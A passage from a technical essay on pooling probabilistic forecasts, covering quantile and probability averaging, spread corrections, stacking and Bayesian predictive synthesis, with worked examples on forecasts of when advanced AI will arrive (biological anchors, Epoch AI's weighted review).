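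In one simulation, the bell-curve networks were already well calibrated. Quantile averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap in CRPS between the average network and the best possible forecast, while probability averaging closed at most 2.5%. In another simulation, the true errors were skewed, so a bell curve was the wrong shape. Probability averaging had the better CRPS for the bell-curve networks, even though its ranges were wider and further from the correct coverage. The two rules tied for the flexible networks, and quantile averaging scored better for the histograms.

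Schulz and Lerch also forecast wind gusts in Germany up to 18 hours ahead. For the bell-curve and flexible networks, probability averaging gave a CRPS at most 1.6% lower than the average network's, and quantile averaging lowered it further. Most of the gain came from the first ten networks, and using more than 20 added little. They limit their recommendation to networks of this kind. They think probability averaging might represent the possible outcomes better if the forecasts came from different models or data.

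A newer study of financial losses supports using wider distributions. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) combines 90 methods of estimating how large a rare loss could be. Value-at-risk is an extreme quantile of an investment's returns, and expected shortfall is the average return beyond it. Two of the strongest combination methods were probability averaging and a type of trimmed mean, both of which give more extreme estimates than a simple average does. This suggests that the simple average underestimated the risk. For a decision that depends on a tail, this result is more relevant than an average score over the whole distribution.

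### Rules for pooling medians and ranges

Besides their negative result for 80% ranges, Song and colleagues derive the rules with the best worst-case guarantee for medians and narrower ranges, assuming that each additional expert adds no more information than the one before. These rules move the average report towards the middle of the possible values.

When n experts report medians, the rule gives their average a weight of only 1/n. If ten experts forecast a share between 0% and 100% and their medians average 80%, the rule gives 53%. Ranges improve the guarantee only if their stated coverage is below 1/√n, which is 32% for ten experts, and the best coverage to ask for is 17%.

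These rules protect against cases in which the experts' reports convey almost none of their evidence. With ten medians, the guaranteed error is only 1% lower than if the analyst ignored the experts. Song and colleagues haven't tested the rules on real forecasts, and the theory doesn't cover waiting times with no upper limit. The rules don't yet justify shrinking a panel's median date towards some midpoint.

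### How much overconfidence it takes

A simple calculation helps explain the pattern. Suppose the forecasters in a panel answer many questions and always state a standard deviation of 10 years. Suppose also that their central estimates vary around the panel's average with a standard deviation of 6 years. The quantile average then has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the probability average has one of 11.7 years. Which rule is better depends on how far off the forecasters typically are, measured here by the root mean squared error.

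| Situation | One forecaster's typical error | Averaged centre's typical error | Rule with the more accurate spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters state the right spread | 10 | 8 | Quantile averaging, though both are too wide |
| Noisy readings of one correct distribution | 11.7 | 10 | Quantile averaging |
| One forecaster is right, but nobody knows which | 13.1 | 11.7 | Probability averaging |
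| Errors twice as large as stated | 20 | 19.1 | Probability averaging, though both are far too narrow |

Slight overconfidence is enough to favour probability averaging. In this example, forecasters claim a typical error of 10 years, and probability averaging has the more accurate spread once their actual typical error exceeds about 12.4 years. When forecasters are badly overconfident, the choice of rule can't correct much of the error in the spread, so the analyst has to correct it directly.

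The effect of bias depends on whether forecasters share it. If they are biased in different directions, their errors and their disagreement grow together. This is the noisy-readings case, and it matches Busetti's result. If they all share a bias, their errors grow but their disagreement doesn't, so the combined distribution needs to be wider than the one quantile averaging provides.

The retrained neural networks are close to the noisy-readings case. Most of Cooke's experts probably belong further down the table, since three-quarters of them failed his test. This reasoning has limits, because the quantile average of the economists' forecasts did better even where a wider distribution would have had a more accurate spread.

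### From repeated forecasts to one distant date

Some of these lessons should carry over to forecasts of dates decades away. People mistype numbers and misread questions at any horizon, so experience at the hub is a good reason to prefer medians to means of raw years. The hub's best model for forecasting cases became the worst within weeks, which is a reason not to rely on a short record. Similarly, an expert who is good at predicting next year's AI benchmark scores may be no better than others at predicting a date in the 2050s.

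Learning the weights for a distant date is harder still. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) addresses a similar problem, combining two forecasts of the time until a weather event. The usual method there is to estimate the weights from past forecasts and their outcomes, but there are no such past cases for the arrival of advanced AI. An analyst could ask AI experts calibration questions like Cooke's that resolve within a year, which would at least identify people whose ranges are far too narrow. The analyst would still have to guess whether the same people are overconfident about longer periods.

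Shared errors are another difficulty. Over hundreds of weekly forecasts, a panel's members will err together, too high in some weeks and too low in others, so the panel's average score can be good. With a forecast of a single date, there are no other forecasts to offset a shared error. If everyone relies on the same mistaken assumption about AI progress, their agreement will make the combined distribution narrow under every rule, and no earlier outcome will have revealed the mistake.

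Cooke's panels seem the closest match to a survey about AI timelines, because their members disagree widely about questions they don't routinely forecast. That favours probability averaging over quantile averaging, but only modestly, since quantile averaging had the better combined score in nearly a third of his studies.

Even the date of the event may not show clearly which rule is right. Take Carla and Dan's original forecasts, with medians of 5 and 40 years, and suppose an analyst thinks the two averages are equally likely to be right. If the event happens at 5 years, a date three times as likely under probability averaging, the analyst should become 75% confident in probability averaging. If it happens at 22.5 years, a date about twice as likely under quantile averaging, the analyst should become 68% confident in quantile averaging. Only a very early date would be decisive. For example,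 an event at one year would be about 130 times as likely under probability averaging.

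## Correcting the spread of a combined distribution

No pooling rule gives the right spread for every panel. An analyst who has a record of past combined forecasts can measure how far off the spread has been and adjust the next forecast.

### What the histogram shows

The usual calibration check uses the *PIT value* (probability integral transform) of each past forecast, which is the height of the combined CDF at the outcome. In a histogram of these values, a hump in the middle means the forecasts were too wide, and a U shape means they were too narrow. A slope indicates bias. For example, if most values fall in the lowest bins, events have been happening earlier than forecast. Several peaks mean the forecasts had the wrong shape.

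Gneiting and Ranjan measure the spread by the variance of the PIT values, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, for calibrated forecasts. A smaller variance means the forecasts were too wide, and a larger one means they were too narrow. But forecasts can have the wrong spread even when their PIT histogram is flat. Wu and Griffin simulated forecasts that alternated between long spells of being too wide and too narrow, and the two errors nearly cancelled in the histogram.

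### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

Hora proved in 2004 that the probability average of two different calibrated forecasts isn't calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan extended this to any number of forecasters and showed that the average is too wide.

1. Let Zᵢ be forecaster i's PIT value. Averaging the CDFs at every date includes averaging them at the date when the event happens, so the pool's PIT value is Z = Σ wᵢZᵢ.
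2. The variance of Z is Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ). No covariance can exceed the largest individual variance, so the variance of Z can't exceed it either.
3. The two are equal only if the forecasters' PIT values always move together perfectly, which the theorem excludes by assuming that the forecasters sometimes disagree. If each forecaster's variance is 1/12, the pool's is therefore smaller.

Suppose two calibrated forecasters have PIT values with a variance of 0.083 each and a correlation of 0.5. The PIT values of their equally weighted average have a variance of 0.083 × 0.75, or about 0.063, so the averaged distribution is too wide. If both forecasters are overconfident, with variances of 0.11 and the same correlation, the average has a variance of 0.0825, very close to the calibrated value. Probability averaging can therefore correct overconfidence without further adjustment.

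### The spread-adjusted pool

The *spread-adjusted pool* squeezes or stretches each forecaster's curve around its own median, then averages the probabilities:

G(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(μᵢ + (x − μᵢ)/c),

where μᵢ is forecaster i's median. Values of c below 1 narrow the curves, values above 1 widen them, and c = 1 gives the ordinary probability average.

The result depends on whether the spread is adjusted in raw years or in logarithms. Stretching Carla's distribution by c = 1.5 in raw years would put 8.5% of her probability before the date of the forecast, so it is better to stretch the logarithms of waiting times. The method also can't remove disagreement between forecasters. As c approaches zero, Carla's and Dan's pooled forecast becomes a 50% chance of exactly 5 years and a 50% chance of exactly 40. And if every forecaster's median is far too early or far too late, no value of c gives the PIT values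 the right variance.

### The beta-transformed pool

The *beta-transformed pool* leaves the individual curves alone and changes the averaged probabilities:

G(x) = B(Σ wᵢFᵢ(x)),

where B is the CDF of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both are 1, nothing changes. If both are 2, B(u) = 3u² − 2u³. A pooled probability of 25% becomes 3 × 0.0625 − 2 × 0.0156, or about 16%, and 10% becomes about 3%. The median stays where it was, and 90% becomes 97%, so both tails shrink.

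Parameters below 1 widen the forecast. If both are 0.5, B(u) = (2/π) arcsin √u, which turns 25% into 33%, 10% into 20% and 90% into 80%. Unequal parameters can correct bias. For instance, α = 2 and β = 1 give B(u) = u², so a pooled 50% becomes 25% and the median moves later.

This correction works the same way in years and in log years because it uses only the pooled probability at each date. It also changes the probability that the event ever happens. If the pooled curve levels off at 80%, setting both parameters to 2 raises that to 90% and halves the chance of "later or never". An analyst who only wants to narrow the range of dates should correct the distribution of dates given that the event happens, then multiply by the original 80%.

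### The centred pool and trimming

The *centred pool*, which Knüppel and Krüger proposed in 2022, removes the variance that comes from disagreement. It moves every forecaster's distribution to the same centre before averaging:

G(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x + mᵢ − m),

where mᵢ is forecaster i's mean and m is the weighted average of the means. The pooled variance is then just the forecasters' average variance. For Carla and Dan, the standard deviation falls from 44 to 37 years. In raw years, however, this shifts Dan's curve 24 years earlier and puts 13% of the pooled probability in the past. If the analyst centres the logarithms of the waits instead, the two curves coincide, and the result is the same as averaging log waits.

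*Trimming* changes the spread by leaving some forecasts out. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl proposed two kinds in 2014, which Taylor and Meng describe. *Exterior trimming* drops the highest and lowest forecasts and usually narrows the result, while *interior trimming* drops the middle ones and usually widens it. If F₍₁₎(x) to F₍ₙ₎(x) are the n forecasters' probabilities at date x in increasing order, dropping k from each end gives

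G(x) = (F₍ₖ₊₁₎(x) + … + F₍ₙ₋ₖ₎(x)) / (n − 2k).

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an event by 2040 at 2%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 80%. Their average is 29%. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts changes the average to 22%, while dropping only the middle one changes it to 32%. The analyst can repeat this at each date or drop the entire distributions with the earliest and latest means.

### Averaging at an angle

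*Angular averaging*, the method that Taylor and Meng propose, covers the range between quantile and probability averaging. The procedure is as follows:

1. Rescale the horizontal axis to a length of one, covering at least the range from the 1% to the 99% quantile of every forecaster.
2. Draw a line that slopes downwards at an angle θ from the horizontal, and mark the point where it crosses each CDF.
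3. Average the horizontal positions of these points, and average their heights. This gives one point on the combined curve.
4. Repeat with many parallel lines and join the points. Taylor and Meng used 1,001 lines.

If a line crosses each forecaster i's CDF Fᵢ at xᵢ, the combined CDF F satisfies F(Σ wᵢxᵢ) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(xᵢ), where wᵢ is the forecaster's weight. Lines at 0° give quantile averaging, and lines at 90° give probability averaging. At every angle, the combined mean is the weighted average of the forecasters' means, and any angle below 90° gives a smaller variance than probability averaging. Yu and colleagues show that their version, in which the lines fan out from fixed points, can produce a distribution narrower than quantile averaging would or wider than probability averaging would.

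The table shows these corrections applied to Carla's and Dan's distributions. The spread-adjusted and centred pools use the logarithm of the wait, and the angular average uses an axis from 0 to 260 years.

| Combined forecast | 10% point, years | 50% point, years | 90% point, years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging | 2.5 | 14.1 | 78.5 | 25% |
| Spread-adjusted, c = 0.8 | 2.9 | 14.1 | 68.5 | 25% |
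| Beta-transformed, both parameters 2 | 4.0 | 14.1 | 50 | 16% |
| Beta-transformed, both parameters 0.5 | 1.3 | 14.1 | 150 | 33% |
| Centred | 5.1 | 14.1 | 39 | 10% |
| Angular, 80° | 5.6 | 16.9 | 74 | 8% |

The corrections narrow the forecast unevenly. The spread-adjusted pool leaves the chance within 5 years at 25%, because 5 years is Carla's median and narrowing her curve doesn't move its median. An angle of 80° cuts the chance within 5 years by two-thirds, even though it sounds close to probability averaging and barely changes the 90% point.

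### How much the corrections have helped

Gneiting and Ranjan tested two of the corrections on three sets of forecasts. The first set came from a simulation in which three forecasters shared some information and each had some of their own, so all were calibrated but none knew everything. The second came from eight weather models forecasting Seattle's maximum temperature two days ahead, and the third from two models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. The table gives average logarithmic scores on new data, where higher is better.

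| | Simulation | Seattle temperature | S&P 500 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes used for fitting | 500 | 500 | 4,133 |
| Best single forecast | −1.992 | −2.041 | 3.458 |
| Probability averaging, fitted weights | −1.922 | −2.010 | 3.469 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | −1.892 | −1.961 | 3.470 |
| Beta-transformed pool | −1.886 | −1.960 | 3.470 |
| Fitted c | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Fitted α and β | 1.49, 1.44 | 1.47, 1.47 | 1.10, 1.08 |

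For Seattle, the beta transform raised the score by 0.05, so the corrected forecasts typically gave about 5% more density to the temperature that occurred. The uncorrected pool was clearly too wide, since its PIT values had a variance of 0.057. The pool of share-return forecasts was already close to calibrated, and correcting it brought almost no improvement.

The forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths were a harder test, because forecasting teams joined and left and the record initially covered only ten weeks. Taylor and Meng compared each method's approximate CRPS with that of equally weighted probability averaging, across 52 national and state series. Exterior trimming was 2.8% better. Angular averaging with performance weights was 2.7% better, but performance weights alone gave a 2.0% improvement, so the angle added little. Interior trimming was 0.9% worse. The beta-transformed pool was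 15% better for the national total but 1.4% worse on average across all the series.

The beta transform did better on electricity prices, where it matched the angular average with performance weights. Taylor and Meng refitted it each time on a full year of daily outcomes. This longer record may explain the difference, although the two data sets differ in other ways too.

The largest gains come from a more flexible method. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2024), in *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings*, start with models that each supply a sample of possible outcomes. They sort each sample and give every rank its own weight:

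F(x) = Σⱼ Σₘ wⱼₘ 1[xⱼ₍ₘ₎ ≤ x],

where xⱼ₍ₘ₎ is the m-th smallest value in model j's sample and all the weights add up to one. Putting more weight on the middle ranks narrows the forecast, and putting more on the lowest ranks shifts it down. The weights that minimize the CRPS on past data are easy to compute, because the average score is a quadratic function of them.

Allen and colleagues tested rank-weighting on hourly wind speeds at 82 Swiss weather stations, using two years of forecasts for fitting and a third year for testing. The rank-weighted forecasts were 10–18% more accurate than a probability average with fitted weights and 20–30% more accurate than one with equal weights. Much of this gain came from correcting the weather models' forecasts, which were too high and too narrow. When each model was corrected first, the fitted weights moved to the middle ranks, as the over-dispersion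 theorem would suggest, and the method was still around 10% more accurate. But it needed 83 weights at each station, one for each sample value from the three models, and a survey panel has no record long enough to fit that many.

### Corrections that change over time

A single fitted correction reflects the average error over the whole record. Wu and Griffin instead update the correction after each outcome, adjusting its parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest logarithmic score. Their method runs five versions that learn at different speeds and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. Another variant uses a small neural network to predict the error from the shape of the current forecast.

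In the simulation with alternating wide and narrow periods, the changing beta correction beat a fixed one by 0.091 per forecast, and adding the network increased the lead to 0.118. When the error was constant, the changing corrections lost by 0.015 to 0.022 because they reacted to noise.

The results on real data were weaker. Combined forecasts of nine exchange rates were mostly close to calibrated, and no correction improved their logarithmic scores significantly. For US inflation, the combined forecasts tended to be too high, and a fixed beta correction had the best logarithmic score, a gain of 0.032. The changing corrections did better on 90% and 95% ranges. Wu and Griffin also prove that the expected gain from any correction can't exceed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the PIT values and a flat one. An analyst whose PIT histogram is nearly flat therefore has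 little to gain from a correction, unless errors in opposite directions are cancelling out.

### Estimating the parameters

Gneiting and Ranjan choose the weights and the correction together, by maximizing the average logarithmic score on past forecasts. If the weights are already fixed, the beta transform needs only the pool's past PIT values u₁, …, uₙ. The analyst chooses α and β to maximize

Σ [(α − 1) ln uⱼ + (β − 1) ln(1 − uⱼ)] − n ln B(α, β),

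where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the beta density total one. Taylor and Meng instead chose the angle that minimized the past CRPS, trying every whole number of degrees.

If the histogram is roughly symmetric, an analyst can simplify the calculation by using a beta distribution with both parameters equal to a. Its variance is 1/(8a + 4), so a measured variance of v gives a = 1/(8v) − 1/2. A variance of 0.05 gives a = 2, and a variance of 0.125 gives a = 0.5.

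Estimates of a from small records are uncertain. If the right value of a is 1.5, the estimate from 20 independent outcomes will typically fall between 0.7 and 2.3, so the analyst may not know whether to narrow the forecast or widen it. With 100 outcomes the range is about 1.1 to 1.9, and with 500 it is 1.3 to 1.7. Forecasts that share errors, such as weekly forecasts during one epidemic wave, provide less information than the same number of independent forecasts.

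Every extra parameter also fits some noise. Under a standard large-sample approximation, fitting k parameters to n outcomes worsens the logarithmic score by an average of k/(2n) per new forecast. If the right correction is a = 1.5, it can improve the score by at most 0.048. A two-parameter correction then needs about 21 outcomes for this improvement to offset the loss from fitting noise, and a 13-parameter correction needs about 135.

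Wu and Griffin's inflation study came near that limit when it fitted a flexible curve with 13 parameters to at most 150 outcomes. The curve lowered the average logarithmic score by 0.045, though this loss was not statistically significant. On a shorter test period of 100 quarters, even the two-parameter beta correction lowered the score, by 0.068. Their fitting already included a penalty that pulls the parameters towards "no correction", a sensible precaution but evidently not always enough. Gneiting and Ranjan recommend considering the plain probability average when data are scarce.

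### When there is only one date

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive has no PIT value until the event happens, so any correction has to use parameters estimated from other questions, such as the same panel's forecasts of next year's benchmark scores or other panels' forecasts in other fields. This assumes that the combined forecast of AI's arrival will be wrong in the same way as the combined forecasts on those questions.

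A correction estimated on one set of questions may not suit another, for two main reasons. People may be more overconfident about decades than about months, and the right correction also depends on how much the panel disagrees. If overconfident forecasters nearly agree, their combined distribution is too narrow and needs widening, but if they disagree widely, it may already be wide enough. An analyst should therefore borrow a correction from questions on which the panel disagreed by a similar amount, relative to its members' stated uncertainty.

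The record of past date forecasts is also misleading if it includes only events that have happened. Suppose a calibrated panel gave each of 50 events a 20% chance of happening by now. About ten will have happened, all with PIT values below 0.2, and an analyst looking only at those ten would conclude that the panel's dates were much too late. To correct this, the analyst includes the events that have not yet happened in the fit, adding ln(1 − B(u)) for each one to the total being maximized, where u is the pooled CDF's value today and B is the beta CDF being fitted.

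Individual forecasters' track records can at least suggest an upper limit on how much to widen the pooled distribution. Suppose the panelists' 80% ranges have contained the outcome only half the time. If their errors follow a bell curve, their stated spreads are too small by a factor of 1.9. Setting c = 1.9 for both Carla and Dan, in log years, widens the pooled 80% range from 2.5–78.5 years to about 1.3–154 years. If this correction makes each forecaster calibrated, the pooled distribution is now too wide, because the over-dispersion theorem shows that averaging differing calibrated forecasts produces too much spread.

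For expert opinion, Gneiting and Ranjan suggest the spread-adjusted pool because it has only one parameter, c, which is easy to interpret. They recommend a value below 1 if the experts are calibrated, and consider c = 1 a useful choice if the experts are overconfident. Taylor and Meng suggest an angle of 45° for an analyst who has no reason to prefer either kind of averaging, and 22.5° or 67.5° for one with a moderate preference. On the COVID-19 data, 67.5° was 1.4% better than probability averaging and 22.5° was 1.6% worse, but nobody could have known in advance which fixed angle would do well. The angle fitted to past data was only 0.8% better than probability averaging.

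For AI timelines, the case for any particular correction is weak. The panelists are probably overconfident, which is a reason to widen the pooled forecast, but probability averaging already widens it when they disagree. It seems best to leave the pooled forecast uncorrected and show how much plausible corrections would change it. For Carla and Dan, beta parameters between 0.5 and 2 give a chance within 5 years of 16% to 33%. The precaution that was worth buying if the chance exceeded 10% is worth buying throughout that range. A plan that depends on the 90% date is much less secure, because the same corrections put that date between 50 and 150 years away.

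## Combining distributions from several quantitative models

Some forecasts of AI's arrival come from quantitative models, which turn inputs such as spending on computing into a distribution of dates. Any rule for pooling people's forecasts also works on the output of models. Choosing the weights is a different problem, because models go wrong in different ways from people.

Two models may share data or an assumption about growth, so that one mistake affects both. A sensible person leaves some room for things they haven't thought of, but a model's distribution covers only the uncertainties its builder included, and all the models being combined may be wrong. Models do have the advantage that an analyst can rerun them with a different input, or with only the data available ten years ago. When two models disagree about a single input, it may be best to build one larger model that allows for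 both values. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) prefer this in principle, but they accept that it is often too much work, so they study ways of combining models that people have fitted separately.

### A mixture with judged weights

In the simplest procedure, the weights are the analyst's own probabilities.

1. Adjust the models' outputs, if necessary, so that they all forecast the same event.
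2. For each model k, judge the probability wₖ that its assumptions are close enough to the truth.
3. Set aside a probability w₀ for the case where no model's assumptions are, and draw a curve F₀ for that case.
4. Average the CDFs: F(x) = w₀F₀(x) + Σ wₖFₖ(x).

Suppose one model gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2035 and another gives it 20%. An analyst who gives each model a 45% chance of being right, and thinks the event would have a 10% chance if both were wrong, gets a combined probability of 0.45 × 60% + 0.45 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%.

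### Bayesian model averaging

*Bayesian model averaging* also produces a mixture, but the weights come from how well each model predicted some data y:

wₖ = p(Mₖ) p(y | Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(Mⱼ) p(y | Mⱼ).

Here p(Mₖ) is the probability the analyst gave model k beforehand. The *marginal likelihood*, p(y | Mₖ), is the density of the data under the model, averaged over the prior distribution of the model's parameters θ:

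p(y | Mₖ) = ∫ p(y | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ.

Suppose two models start with equal probability and their log marginal likelihoods differ by 5. The better model's marginal likelihood is e⁵, or about 148, times as high, so its weight is 148/149, or 99.3%. If one model typically gives each observation only 10% more density than the other, the difference will reach 5 after about 50 observations.

The lead usually keeps growing as data accumulate, so the weights settle on one model, which is what we want if one of the models is true. Yao and colleagues give an example in which none of them is. The data come from a normal curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidate models are normal curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. With each observation, the model centred on 3 gains an average of 0.1 in log marginal likelihood over the model centred on 4, so after about 50 observations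 it typically has over 99% of the weight, even though its centre is wrong. The weights are probabilities that each model is the true one, assuming that one of them is, and here that assumption is false.

The weights also depend on priors that may have been chosen almost arbitrarily. If the data put a parameter between −1 and 1, priors with scales of 10 and 100 are both nearly flat over that range and give practically the same fitted model. But Yao and colleagues point out that switching to the wider prior divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 10.

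Listing near-copies of a model also distorts the weights. In a typical sample of 15 from the example above, the model centred on 3 gets about 82% of the weight and the model centred on 4 gets 18%. If the analyst lists the model centred on 4 five times, its copies together get about 53%.

### Stacking

In *stacking*, the analyst chooses the mixture that best predicts data held out from fitting, without assuming that any of the models is true.

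1. Leave out one observation yᵢ, fit every model to the rest, and record the density pₖ,₋ᵢ(yᵢ) that each model gives to the missing observation.
2. Repeat this for all n observations.
3. Find the weights, zero or more and adding up to one, that maximize (1/n) Σᵢ ln Σₖ wₖ pₖ,₋ᵢ(yᵢ).
4. Refit each model to all the data and mix the results using those weights.

Suppose model A gives a density of 0.4 to half the outcomes and 0.1 to the other half, while model B gives them 0.1 and 0.3, and neither model has parameters to fit. After 40 outcomes, Bayesian model averaging gives A 99.7% of the weight. Stacking gives A 58%, and would still do so after 4,000 outcomes, because the mixture avoids the very low densities each model produces on its own. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) show in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* that stacking helps most in cases like this, where different models do well on different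 inputs. They also let the weights vary with the inputs.

In the example with eight normal curves and plenty of data, stacking puts about 62% of the weight on the model centred on 3 and 38% on the model centred on 4. The average log score is about 0.01 below the best possible, compared with 0.08 below for the model centred on 3 alone. The mixture can't match the true distribution exactly, because it is slightly too wide. Adding copies of a model doesn't change the stacked forecast, apart from numerical noise.

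Yao, Vehtari and colleagues also tested the methods on regressions where the outcome depended on 15 variables. When each candidate model used only one variable, so that all were wrong, stacking gave the best log scores at almost every sample size. When one candidate was correct, most methods identified it given enough data, but its priors prevented Bayesian model averaging from doing so. The researchers also found that stacking was unstable in very small samples and that leave-one-out estimates were poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

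Weights can also be chosen by criteria other than the log score in step 3. In *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) chose weights for both accuracy and stock costs, and got more balanced results than simple averaging on Walmart sales and Royal Air Force spare parts.

An analyst can also stack models with a logarithmic pool in place of a mixture. The difficulty is that every trial set of weights needs a new constant to make the pooled density total one. Yao, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Locking and Quacking*, get around this with the *Hyvärinen score*. For a density q, it is

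2(ln q)″ + ((ln q)′)²,

evaluated at the outcome, and lower is better. The constant only shifts ln q up or down, so it disappears from the slopes.

They tried this on two models of a normal outcome. One fixed the variance at 1 and estimated the centre, while the other fixed the centre at 0 and estimated the variance. In one scenario the true centre was 4 and the true variance 3, so both models were wrong. With plenty of data, the first model's fitted curve is centred on 4 with a variance of 1, and the second's is centred on 0 with a variance of 19. A weight of about 0.31 on the narrower curve minimizes the Hyvärinen score, and gives a pool centred on 3.6 with a variance of 2.9. Over 100 repetitions of each of four scenarios, the method was always among the best on the log score. It works only for continuous outcomes, and drawing random values from the pool is harder than from a mixture. If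 one model gives a date zero probability, the pool still does too.

### Bayesian predictive synthesis

Stacking can choose between models but can't correct an error that they all share. If every model's dates are ten years too late, so is every mixture of them. *Bayesian predictive synthesis* treats the models' distributions as evidence about the outcome and learns how to translate them. McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, give the general formula

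p(y | h₁, …, h_J) = ∫ α(y | x₁, …, x_J) Π hⱼ(xⱼ) dx,

where hⱼ is model j's density. To draw from the result, one draws a value xⱼ from each model, then draws y from the *synthesis function* α. If α always picks one of the xⱼ at random with fixed probabilities, the result is an ordinary mixture. McAlinn and West use a regression instead:

y = θ₀ + Σ θⱼxⱼ + error.

The constant θ₀ can remove a shared bias, and the coefficients needn't be positive or add up to one. The coefficients also account for overlap between models. Suppose models A, B and C each have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, A and B have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and C is uncorrelated with both. The regression gives A and B coefficients of 0.32 each and C a coefficient of 0.60, so A and B together have about as much influence as C.

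McAlinn and West combined four models of US inflation, letting the coefficients change over time, and tested the results on forecasts from 1990 to 2014. The combination's mean squared error was at least 10% lower than that of any single model or other combination method they tried, both one quarter and one year ahead.

*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to the European Central Bank's survey of inflation forecasters, who often skip rounds. Averaging only the replies received makes the combined forecast jump when someone with unusual views leaves. Because the forecasters' errors are strongly correlated, the adapted method uses the replies received to infer the missing ones. Over nearly 25 years of data, it was more accurate and better calibrated than weighting the forecasters equally. A regular review of AI models has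 the same problem whenever someone retires a model or publishes a new one.

A newer version lets the weights depend on the outcome, so that one model can count for more at early dates and another at late ones. Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, set

wₖ(x) = exp(sₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)), with sₖ = aₖ + bₖxₖ + cₖxₖ².

The 1 in the denominator comes from a baseline distribution, which covers the possibility that the list of models is incomplete, much as F₀ does in the judged mixture. In a simulation where one model was right in the centre and the other in the tails, this method had an average log score of −2.469 after training on 1,000 outcomes, compared with −2.499 for a mixture with fixed weights. After only ten outcomes, the fixed-weight mixture scored better, at −2.500 against −2.531. These figures come from a single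 run of each set-up.

Matano and Irie also used five quantiles that an expert gave for each programme's revenue at two cinemas. Compared with fitting a normal curve to the quantiles, the method raised the log score from −0.059 to −0.047 at the first cinema and from −0.325 to −0.213 at the second. They had 52 past programmes to learn from at the first and 42 at the second.

### The biological anchors model

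The best-known early model of AI's arrival is itself a mixture with judged weights. Ajeya Cotra published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* in 2020. TAI is transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI describes it, the model starts from several hypotheses about how much compute it takes to train such a system. They include the amount of computation a human brain does in a lifetime, the amount that evolution needed to produce the brain, and estimates based on the size of the brain or the genome. Each hypothesis a gives a distribution for the required compute Cₐ. Cotra weighted these and compared them with A(t), the compute that developers could afford in year t:

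P(TAI by t) = Σ wₐ P(Cₐ ≤ A(t)).

A(t) depends on hardware prices, willingness to spend and improvements in algorithms, which achieve more with each operation. The result was an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Two years later, Cotra's own median was 2040.

The weights spread the risk of being wrong about Cₐ but not about A(t), because every hypothesis uses the same forecast of A(t). Suppose three hypotheses, with weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, put the requirement at exactly 10^28, 10^33 and 10^40 operations. If developers can afford 10^27 operations now and gain half an order of magnitude a year, they reach these levels in 2, 12 and 26 years, and the median wait is 12 years. If growth is half as fast, all three waits double, so the median doubles whatever the weights, here to 24 years.

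### Epoch AI's weighted review

Epoch AI later reviewed five models of this kind. The review's main survey data date from 2022. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they judged its assumptions and method to be essentially accurate, and Epoch AI averaged the weights.

| Model | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
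| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Insights-based | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Combined | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 |

The semi-informative priors model treats past AI research as a series of failed trials and estimates the chance that the next one succeeds. The phase transitions model extrapolates from earlier jumps in how economies grow, and the insights-based model extrapolates from the rate of important discoveries. The last model forecasts when computers will be able to simulate a whole human brain.

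Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities because each model rests on different assumptions. The same argument supports using a mixture when one forecaster may be right. Before averaging, Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to each model. Averaging the published probabilities directly gives 29% by 2050 and 51% by 2100, so the curve fitting seems to have changed the result by two or three percentage points.

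The weights matter much more. Individual staff members gave biological anchors weights from 0.14 to 0.83. Applying each person's weights to the published probabilities gives between a 16% and a 41% chance by 2050. For the person at the low end, the combined chance is still only 33% by 2100. Whether the results are even more sensitive to the pooling method, as Epoch AI warns, depends on which methods one compares. The geometric mean of odds would give 24% by 2050, not far from 29%, but quantile averaging in years would move the median from 2089 to some time after 2100.

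Epoch AI pooled five judgement-based forecasts separately, using the geometric mean of odds, reasoning that the forecasters had already taken everything into account. The pooled forecast gave a 57% probability by 2050 and a median of 2045. One of the five came from the forecasting team Samotsvety. For this one, Epoch AI fitted curves to the eight members' individual forecasts and pooled the curves in the same way. The median was 2043, and the results differed only slightly from the team's own.

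### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project forecasts a nearer milestone, the *automated coder*, which is an AI that a leading AI company would keep over its entire staff of human software engineers if it had to choose. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

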